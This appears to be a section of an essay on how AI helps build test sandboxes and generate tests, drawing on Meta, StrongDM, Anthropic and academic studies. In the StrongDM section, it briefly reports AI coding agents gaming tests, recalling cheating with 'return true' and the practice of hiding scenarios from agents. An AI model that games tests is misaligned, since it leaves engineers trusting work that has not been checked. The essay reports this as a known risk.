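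AI has reduced the work needed to build realistic sandboxes and to test more widely. The evidence that it helps is stronger for wider testing, because engineers have confirmed some of the faults that AI-written tests found. A sandbox's realism seems to depend mostly on how much of the real service its builder can observe, which a better model doesn't change much.

### Standing in for outside services

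The shop's sandbox replaces the card processor with a stand-in that always answers promptly. A common improvement, described in *Opaque Service Virtualisation* (2016), is to record the requests a system sends to a real service, along with the replies, and use them to imitate the service. But the recordings contain no reply to a request that nobody has sent before. *MIRAGE* (Zhang, 2026) gives the example of Sock Shop, a demonstration web shop whose payment service declines charges above $100. If nobody has recorded a declined payment, the imitation approves a charge of $100.01.

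Zhang instead tried using a language model to simulate the service. The model reads the available evidence, such as the service's source code, and writes a reply to each request as it arrives. To check the replies, Zhang ran 110 scenarios against both the real services and the simulated ones. A scenario counted as a match only if every reply matched.

| What the stand-in used | Replies had the right structure | Replies also had the right values |
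|---|---|---|
| Recorded traffic without the contents of replies | 11% | 0% |
| Recorded replies, adapted to each request | 37% | 7% |
| AI, without the service's source code | 33% | 18% |
| The same, plus one example reply for each kind of request | 77% | 40% |
| AI, with the service's source code | 99% | 93% |

The recordings did badly partly because Zhang chose many scenarios involving errors and unusual cases, which the recordings lacked. They would do better on ordinary requests. The AI's 93% is impressive, but it requires the service's source code, and a company that has the code can often run the real service in its sandbox. The shop doesn't have the card processor's code, so 18% or 40% is a better guide for the shop.

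Zhang gave two more capable models the 90 scenarios that the AI had failed without source code, and together they fixed only 11. With the example replies added, the original model got the structure right in 56 of the other 79. If this holds for larger services, collecting real replies from the card processor will improve the shop's sandbox more than waiting for better models.

The services in this study were small, and Zhang didn't count speed as part of a match. The AI took 1.5 to 3 seconds to answer each request, so a sandbox built this way can't show whether the shop can handle the processor's real response times. Zhang also ran eight complete tests of one program, and each gave the same verdict with the stand-ins as with the real services. With only eight tests, the true disagreement rate could still be about 30%.

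### Copies built by coding agents

StrongDM, whose software manages users' permissions across connected services, uses coding agents to build copies of services it doesn't own. StrongDM's *Digital Twin Universe* lists copies of Okta, Jira, Slack, Google Docs, Google Drive and Google Sheets. Willison (2026), in *How StrongDM’s AI team build serious software*, describes the process as he understood it. The team gives an agent a service's full public documentation, and the agent writes a copy of the service as a single program. The copy must also work with the most popular client libraries, the code packages customers use to connect to the real service. StrongDM then compares the copy with the live service until the team stops finding differences, and runs thousands of scenarios an hour against the copy without usage limits or fees.

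StrongDM has said a lot about volume but much less about accuracy. It doesn't report how many comparisons it made or how many differences it found, and how soon a team stops finding differences depends on how thoroughly it looks. These are also a vendor's claims about its own method.

The client libraries are a sensible target because many customers depend on them, but they mostly test the form of requests and replies. For example, the real chat service might take thirty seconds to shut out a user who has lost permission, while the copy does it at once. Every library would work with both, so StrongDM's engineers would not see in the sandbox that a dismissed employee can still read messages for thirty seconds.

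This matters more for StrongDM than for most companies, because its rules forbid people to write or review code. The team hides its scenarios from the coding agents, the same precaution as hiding tests. An AI model then judges the results by what StrongDM calls satisfaction, the share of observed runs that would probably satisfy the user. Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* recalls an episode of cheating with the code "return true" and warns that subtler versions will be harder to catch. The method may also be expensive. StrongDM's benchmark is at least $1,000 a day in AI use for each engineer. Willison puts that at $20,000 a month and finds the approach far less interesting at that price.

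### Real requests as tests

Recorded traffic may be more useful as a source of requests than of replies. The shop can save a day's customer requests, send them to both the old version and the new one, and compare the answers. Shadowing does the same with live requests, then discards the new version's answers. Intercom does this when it runs rewritten code beside the old. Because the requests come from real customers, their mixture matches the operational profile and nobody has to estimate it. If both versions give identical answers, that is good evidence that the new version will handle similar traffic as the old one does.

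Replaying recorded requests works best for testing changes that shouldn't alter the system's responses. If an online shop redesigns its order page, every response will differ, and somebody has to decide which differences are mistakes. Replaying requests that place orders would charge customers again, so the shop must use a stand-in for the card processor, and any mistakes in the stand-in carry over into the test. A recording from a quiet day also lacks the traffic of a holiday sale, though the shop can replay it at ten times the original speed to see how the system behaves under load.

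### Emulators of cloud services

Teams that test infrastructure changes often use a cloud emulator, a program that responds to the same commands as a cloud provider but creates no real machines or networks. Tests on a real cloud are slow and cost money, and *Fidelity of Cloud Emulators*, by Mazhar, Alam and colleagues, adds that outsiders can't see how the cloud works inside. An emulator's mistakes can let a harmful change through. One popular emulator lets a program delete a private network that still has an internet gateway attached, but Amazon's real service rejects the request. A change that does this would pass in the sandbox and stop partway in production.

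Emulators often behave differently from the real services. Mazhar (2024) compared the two on 255 commands across five Azure and Amazon services and found that 94 commands (37%) behaved differently. Some of these differences cause false alarms rather than missed faults. The emulators were well established and built mostly by hand.

*A Case for Learned Cloud Emulators* (Bhatnagar, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI can build better emulators by reading the cloud provider's documentation. According to the paper, LocalStack, the most mature emulator, covers only 95 of Amazon's 240 or so services, most of them partially, after ten years and more than 800 contributors.

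In this method, the AI describes each cloud resource as a state machine instead of writing ordinary program code. A state machine is a list of the conditions a resource can be in and the commands that move it from one to another. A public internet address, for example, is either in use or idle, and nobody may delete it while it is attached to a network card. The AI has to write these rules in a small language with only four operations, which leaves less room for mistakes. Automatic checks then reject descriptions that can't be right, such as one in which a command that should only read information also changes it. The system then generates sequences of commands that reach each rule, runs them on both the emulator and the real cloud, and asks the AI whether each difference comes from its own description or from the documentation.

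Bhatnagar and colleagues tested an early version of their emulator on 12 sequences of Amazon commands, before comparing it with the real cloud and correcting it, and it matched the real service on 11. An emulator that the same model wrote directly from the documentation matched on only 3. It wrongly reported success when asked to start a machine that was already running, for example, where Amazon returns an error. The comparison suggests that the method of building the emulator matters a good deal, but 11 out of 12 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 62% to nearly 100%. The new emulator also accepted all 45 commands of Amazon's network firewall, compared with 5 in an existing emulator, although accepting a command is easier than responding to it correctly.

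Even an emulator that answered every command correctly would leave out much of how a real system behaves. *A Consolidated Deployment Edition of a Microservice Core-Banking Platform* (2026) reports tests of banking software on an emulated Amazon cloud and describes their limits. The emulator copied the services' commands but not their speed or the way they reject requests under heavy use. All the traffic stayed on one machine, and the substitute for Amazon's load balancer handled failures differently. The tests could fairly compare two versions of the software, but they couldn't predict how fast either would run in production.

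### Tests built around planted faults

An AI can write a thousand tests that never fail, so testing more widely requires a way to tell useful tests from useless ones. One way is to plant a fault in the code and keep only the tests that catch it. Researchers call the faulty version a mutant.

*Mutation-Guided LLM-based Test Generation at Meta* (Foster, Harper and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta did this with privacy faults in late 2024. One AI agent read a past privacy fault and wrote similar faults into other code. A second judged whether each alteration changed what the program does. A third wrote a test that passed on the original code and failed on the altered version. The system covered 10,795 classes (units of program code) and produced 9,095 altered versions that Meta's existing tests did not catch. The judging agent accepted 4,660 of these as real faults, and the system wrote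 571 tests, about one for every eight accepted faults.

Engineers at Messenger and WhatsApp accepted 73% of the tests they reviewed and judged 36% relevant to privacy. Of the 571 tests, 277 ran only code that existing tests already ran. They caught planted faults by using different data or checking something new, so a team that judged tests only by how much additional code they ran would have discarded them.

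These are Meta's own figures, and they measure how useful engineers found the tests. Every test had to pass on the current code, so the tests protect against future mistakes but can't reveal existing faults. Academic results look better but come from easier material. *Mutation-Guided Unit Test Generation with a Large Language Model* (2025) reports catching about 89% of planted faults in two sets of small practice programs, while Meta's system had to catch faults that the company's existing tests had missed.

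Meta has since tried something closer to what an approver needs. *Just-in-Time Catching Test Generation at Meta* (Becker, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that generates tests when an engineer submits a change and looks for tests that pass on the old version but fail on the new one. In the better of its two methods, the AI guesses what the change is for, lists ways it could go wrong, plants each of those faults in the old version, and writes tests to catch them. The system then runs those tests on the actual change. A failure may mean the change is faulty, or only that the engineer meant to alter that behaviour.

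To separate the two, Meta filtered the failures through fixed rules and AI judges, and then asked the engineers. The study covers 22,126 generated tests. Over about six weeks, Meta sent engineers 41 reports, of which they confirmed 8 as real faults. Meta concluded that 4 of those would have caused severe failures in production. The other 33 reports were presumably false alarms, and engineers said that dismissing one took a few minutes. At five minutes each, engineers spent less than three hours on false alarms to prevent four severe failures, which is well worth the time. That estimate leaves out the spare computing Meta used overnight and the hundreds of flagged changes that reviewers examined by hand while the filters were in development. Meta also ran the system only on changes it considered risky.

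The study has no figure for harmful changes that the generated tests missed, so it doesn't show how far the tests lowered Meta's miss rate. The tests also have to pass on the old version, so they are good at detecting that a change broke something but poor at judging anything new. They could catch an AI agent that breaks the shop's old order page while adding a new one, but they would have nothing in the old version to compare the new page with.

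### Controlling time and failure

Some faults appear only when events happen in a particular order, which an ordinary test run leaves to chance. Engineers can control that order by replacing the network, the clock and all outside services with stand-ins run by a simulator, which determines what happens next. If the simulator records its choices, engineers can repeat any run exactly, so they can reliably reproduce a fault that appears only once in a million runs.

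*Building Reliable Cloud Services Using P# (Experience Report)* (2020) describes testing a cloud service this way. The simulator could make any timer run out at any moment, without waiting for a real clock. Engineers also wrote a stand-in for Azure Storage, in about 800 lines, that sometimes saved the data and then reported an error, as the real service can. If the card processor does the same to the online shop, it takes the payment but the shop gets an error, tries again and charges the customer twice.

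Most of the failures that Yuan and colleagues studied were certain to happen once the right events occurred in the right order, so a simulator could in principle reproduce many of them. Beyond small programs, though, there are too many possible orders to try them all, so engineers can only test a sample. Two tasks with ten steps each can interleave in 184,756 ways, and three such tasks in about 5.6 trillion. At 1,000 runs a second, a simulator could try every order for two tasks in about three minutes, but it would need about 176 years for three.

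AI can write the stand-ins, which used to be the main expense, and choose which failures to inject. An agent might read the shop's code, list the 12 outside services it depends on, and make each one refuse a request, hang, send a wrong answer, or do the work and lose the reply. Testing these 48 failures one at a time, and then every pair of failures in different services, takes 1,104 runs, or about 18 hours at a minute each. The list includes a slow card processor, so the agent would have exposed the retry code that brought down 1,000 shops in the earlier example. StrongDM cites the freedom to try dangerous failures as a reason for building its copies, but it doesn't report how many faults it found that way.

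Speakers in a talk summarised by AI Engineer (2026) argued that this kind of simulation can introduce network failures but doesn't capture everything involved in running a cloud-scale service. Provisioning machines for customers, for example, is a different class of work from running one good program.

### A reviewer that can see more of the code

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, a postmortem from April 2026, describes a bug that passed a wide range of checks. Claude Code normally keeps a record of the model's earlier reasoning. On 26 March, Anthropic released a change meant to save money by clearing old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session that had been idle for over an hour. The bug made the program clear it at every turn for the rest of the session, and users found Claude forgetful and repetitive. Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April.

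The change had passed several human and automated code reviews, unit tests, end-to-end tests, and use by Anthropic's own staff. Two unrelated experiments made the bug harder to reproduce, and one of them hid it in most sessions even when staff tested the public version. The sandbox differed from production in a way nobody had planned. But an idle hour was enough to trigger the bug, so a simulator that controls the clock could skip the hour, send two messages, and check that the reasoning was still there after the second.

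Anthropic later reran its AI reviewer on the faulty changes. Claude Opus 4.7 found the bug when it had access to all the relevant code repositories, but the older Opus 4.6 missed it. Anthropic is now giving its reviewer access to more repositories. The result fits Zhang's finding that what a model can see matters a great deal, although the choice of model mattered here too. This was only one bug, and Anthropic already knew which changes to check. Anthropic, which sells the model, also doesn't report how many false warnings Opus 4.7 raises, which an approver would want to know.

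Another fault in the same postmortem shows what wider testing can find. Anthropic added an instruction telling the model to keep its answers short, after weeks of internal testing and a set of evaluations that showed no decline. After users complained, engineers removed lines of the instructions one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop in quality. The engineers could have run the broader set before release, and Anthropic now plans to do so for every such change.

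### Whether a sweep would have found Microsoft's defect

The Microsoft 365 defect would be harder for AI to catch in a sandbox, because the failure needed newer machines, extra Teams traffic, missing capacity and peak load together. An AI agent could automatically test many combinations of such conditions. Four core counts, five traffic mixes, four levels of lost capacity and five levels of load make 400 combinations. At half an hour each, testing them all would take 200 hours on one machine, or ten hours on twenty.

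But nobody knew in advance that these four variables were the ones that mattered. Adding ten more with four settings each, such as software version and memory size, would multiply the number of combinations by about a million, and testing them all would take 24,000 years on one machine.

Testers can avoid most of that by choosing settings at random. Each run has a 1 in 400 chance of having the right settings for the four variables that matter, however many other variables change. About 1,200 runs would therefore give a 95% chance of triggering the defect, unless another setting hides it. That would take 600 machine-hours, which Microsoft could easily spare. Leaving out a variable that matters is a bigger problem than the number of combinations. If every machine in the lab has 16 cores, for example, testers won't find the defect however many runs they do.

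A sweep can also miss a failure if its range of settings is too narrow. In the earlier invented example, the lock limits each server to 200,000 connections a second, and peak load with Teams traffic reaches 175,000 per server. If the sweep removes at most 10% of capacity, each remaining server gets about 194,000 and the test passes. At a 15% loss, each gets about 206,000 and the test fails.

An engineer who understood how servers slow down could do much better than a sweep. In that example, the engineer would raise the load on one machine of each type until it failed. The 16-core machine would fail at 160,000 connections a second. A machine with four times the cores should handle about four times as many, but it would fail at 200,000, which would suggest a shared lock or something like it. This takes two runs and no knowledge of Teams or lost capacity. An AI agent could do the same, but it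 would need a newer server to test on and a reason to compare machine types. A routine comparison of the lab's inventory with production's could provide that reason, since a program can list every difference between the two without having to identify which ones are dangerous.

### When the copy and the code share a mistake

The main objection to AI-built sandboxes is that the copy of a system and the change being tested on it may rely on the same wrong information. Suppose the card processor's documentation says that the processor ignores a repeated charge for 24 hours, but the real limit is one hour. One AI agent reads the documentation and writes code that retries failed charges overnight. Another reads it and builds the copy of the processor. Every test passes, but in production some customers pay twice. Using a different model to build the copy wouldn't help much if it read the same documentation.

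Only a comparison with the real service can expose such a mistake, and the comparison covers only the requests that somebody tries. Bhatnagar and colleagues accept that documentation may be wrong or out of date, and they don't promise that their comparison with the real cloud is complete. StrongDM values its copies for testing failures that would be dangerous or impossible to cause in the live service, but nobody can safely check whether a copy behaves like the original during those failures.

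Defenders of the copies can reply that engineers can add each surprise in production to the sandbox, so that it improves with use. This removes frequent surprises much faster than rare ones. Suppose production has 100 quirks that the sandbox lacks. Ten of them each cause trouble about once a month, and the other 90 each do so about once in ten years. At first there are nearly 11 surprises a month. If engineers add every quirk to the sandbox after it first causes trouble, then a year later there is less than one surprise a month. But the sandbox still lacks about 81 of the 100 quirks, and a rare one may be as damaging as Microsoft's.

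Engineers can learn about these quirks without waiting for outages. The real card processor answers thousands of the shop's requests every day. The shop can send the same requests to its copy, with card numbers removed, and flag every reply that differs. An AI agent can then correct the copy, and the comparison will also show when the processor changes its behaviour. Comparing replies is probably the best use of recorded traffic, because it measures the copy's accuracy on real customer requests. It won't show how the copy behaves in a failure that the real processor hasn't had yet.

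Sharing a sandbox would help shops correct it faster. If 1,000 shops tested against the same copy of the card processor, a mistake that one shop found in it could be fixed for all of them. But until someone found the mistake, it could hide the same fault from every shop and let that fault reach all 1,000.

A company can decide whether to spend money on wider testing or a more realistic sandbox by trying to reproduce each new outage in the sandbox as it stood the day before the faulty change was released. The company needed wider testing if a suitable test can reproduce the failure there, and more realism if no test can. If 9 of a year's 12 outages can be reproduced this way, better copies of outside services could have helped with at most the other 3.
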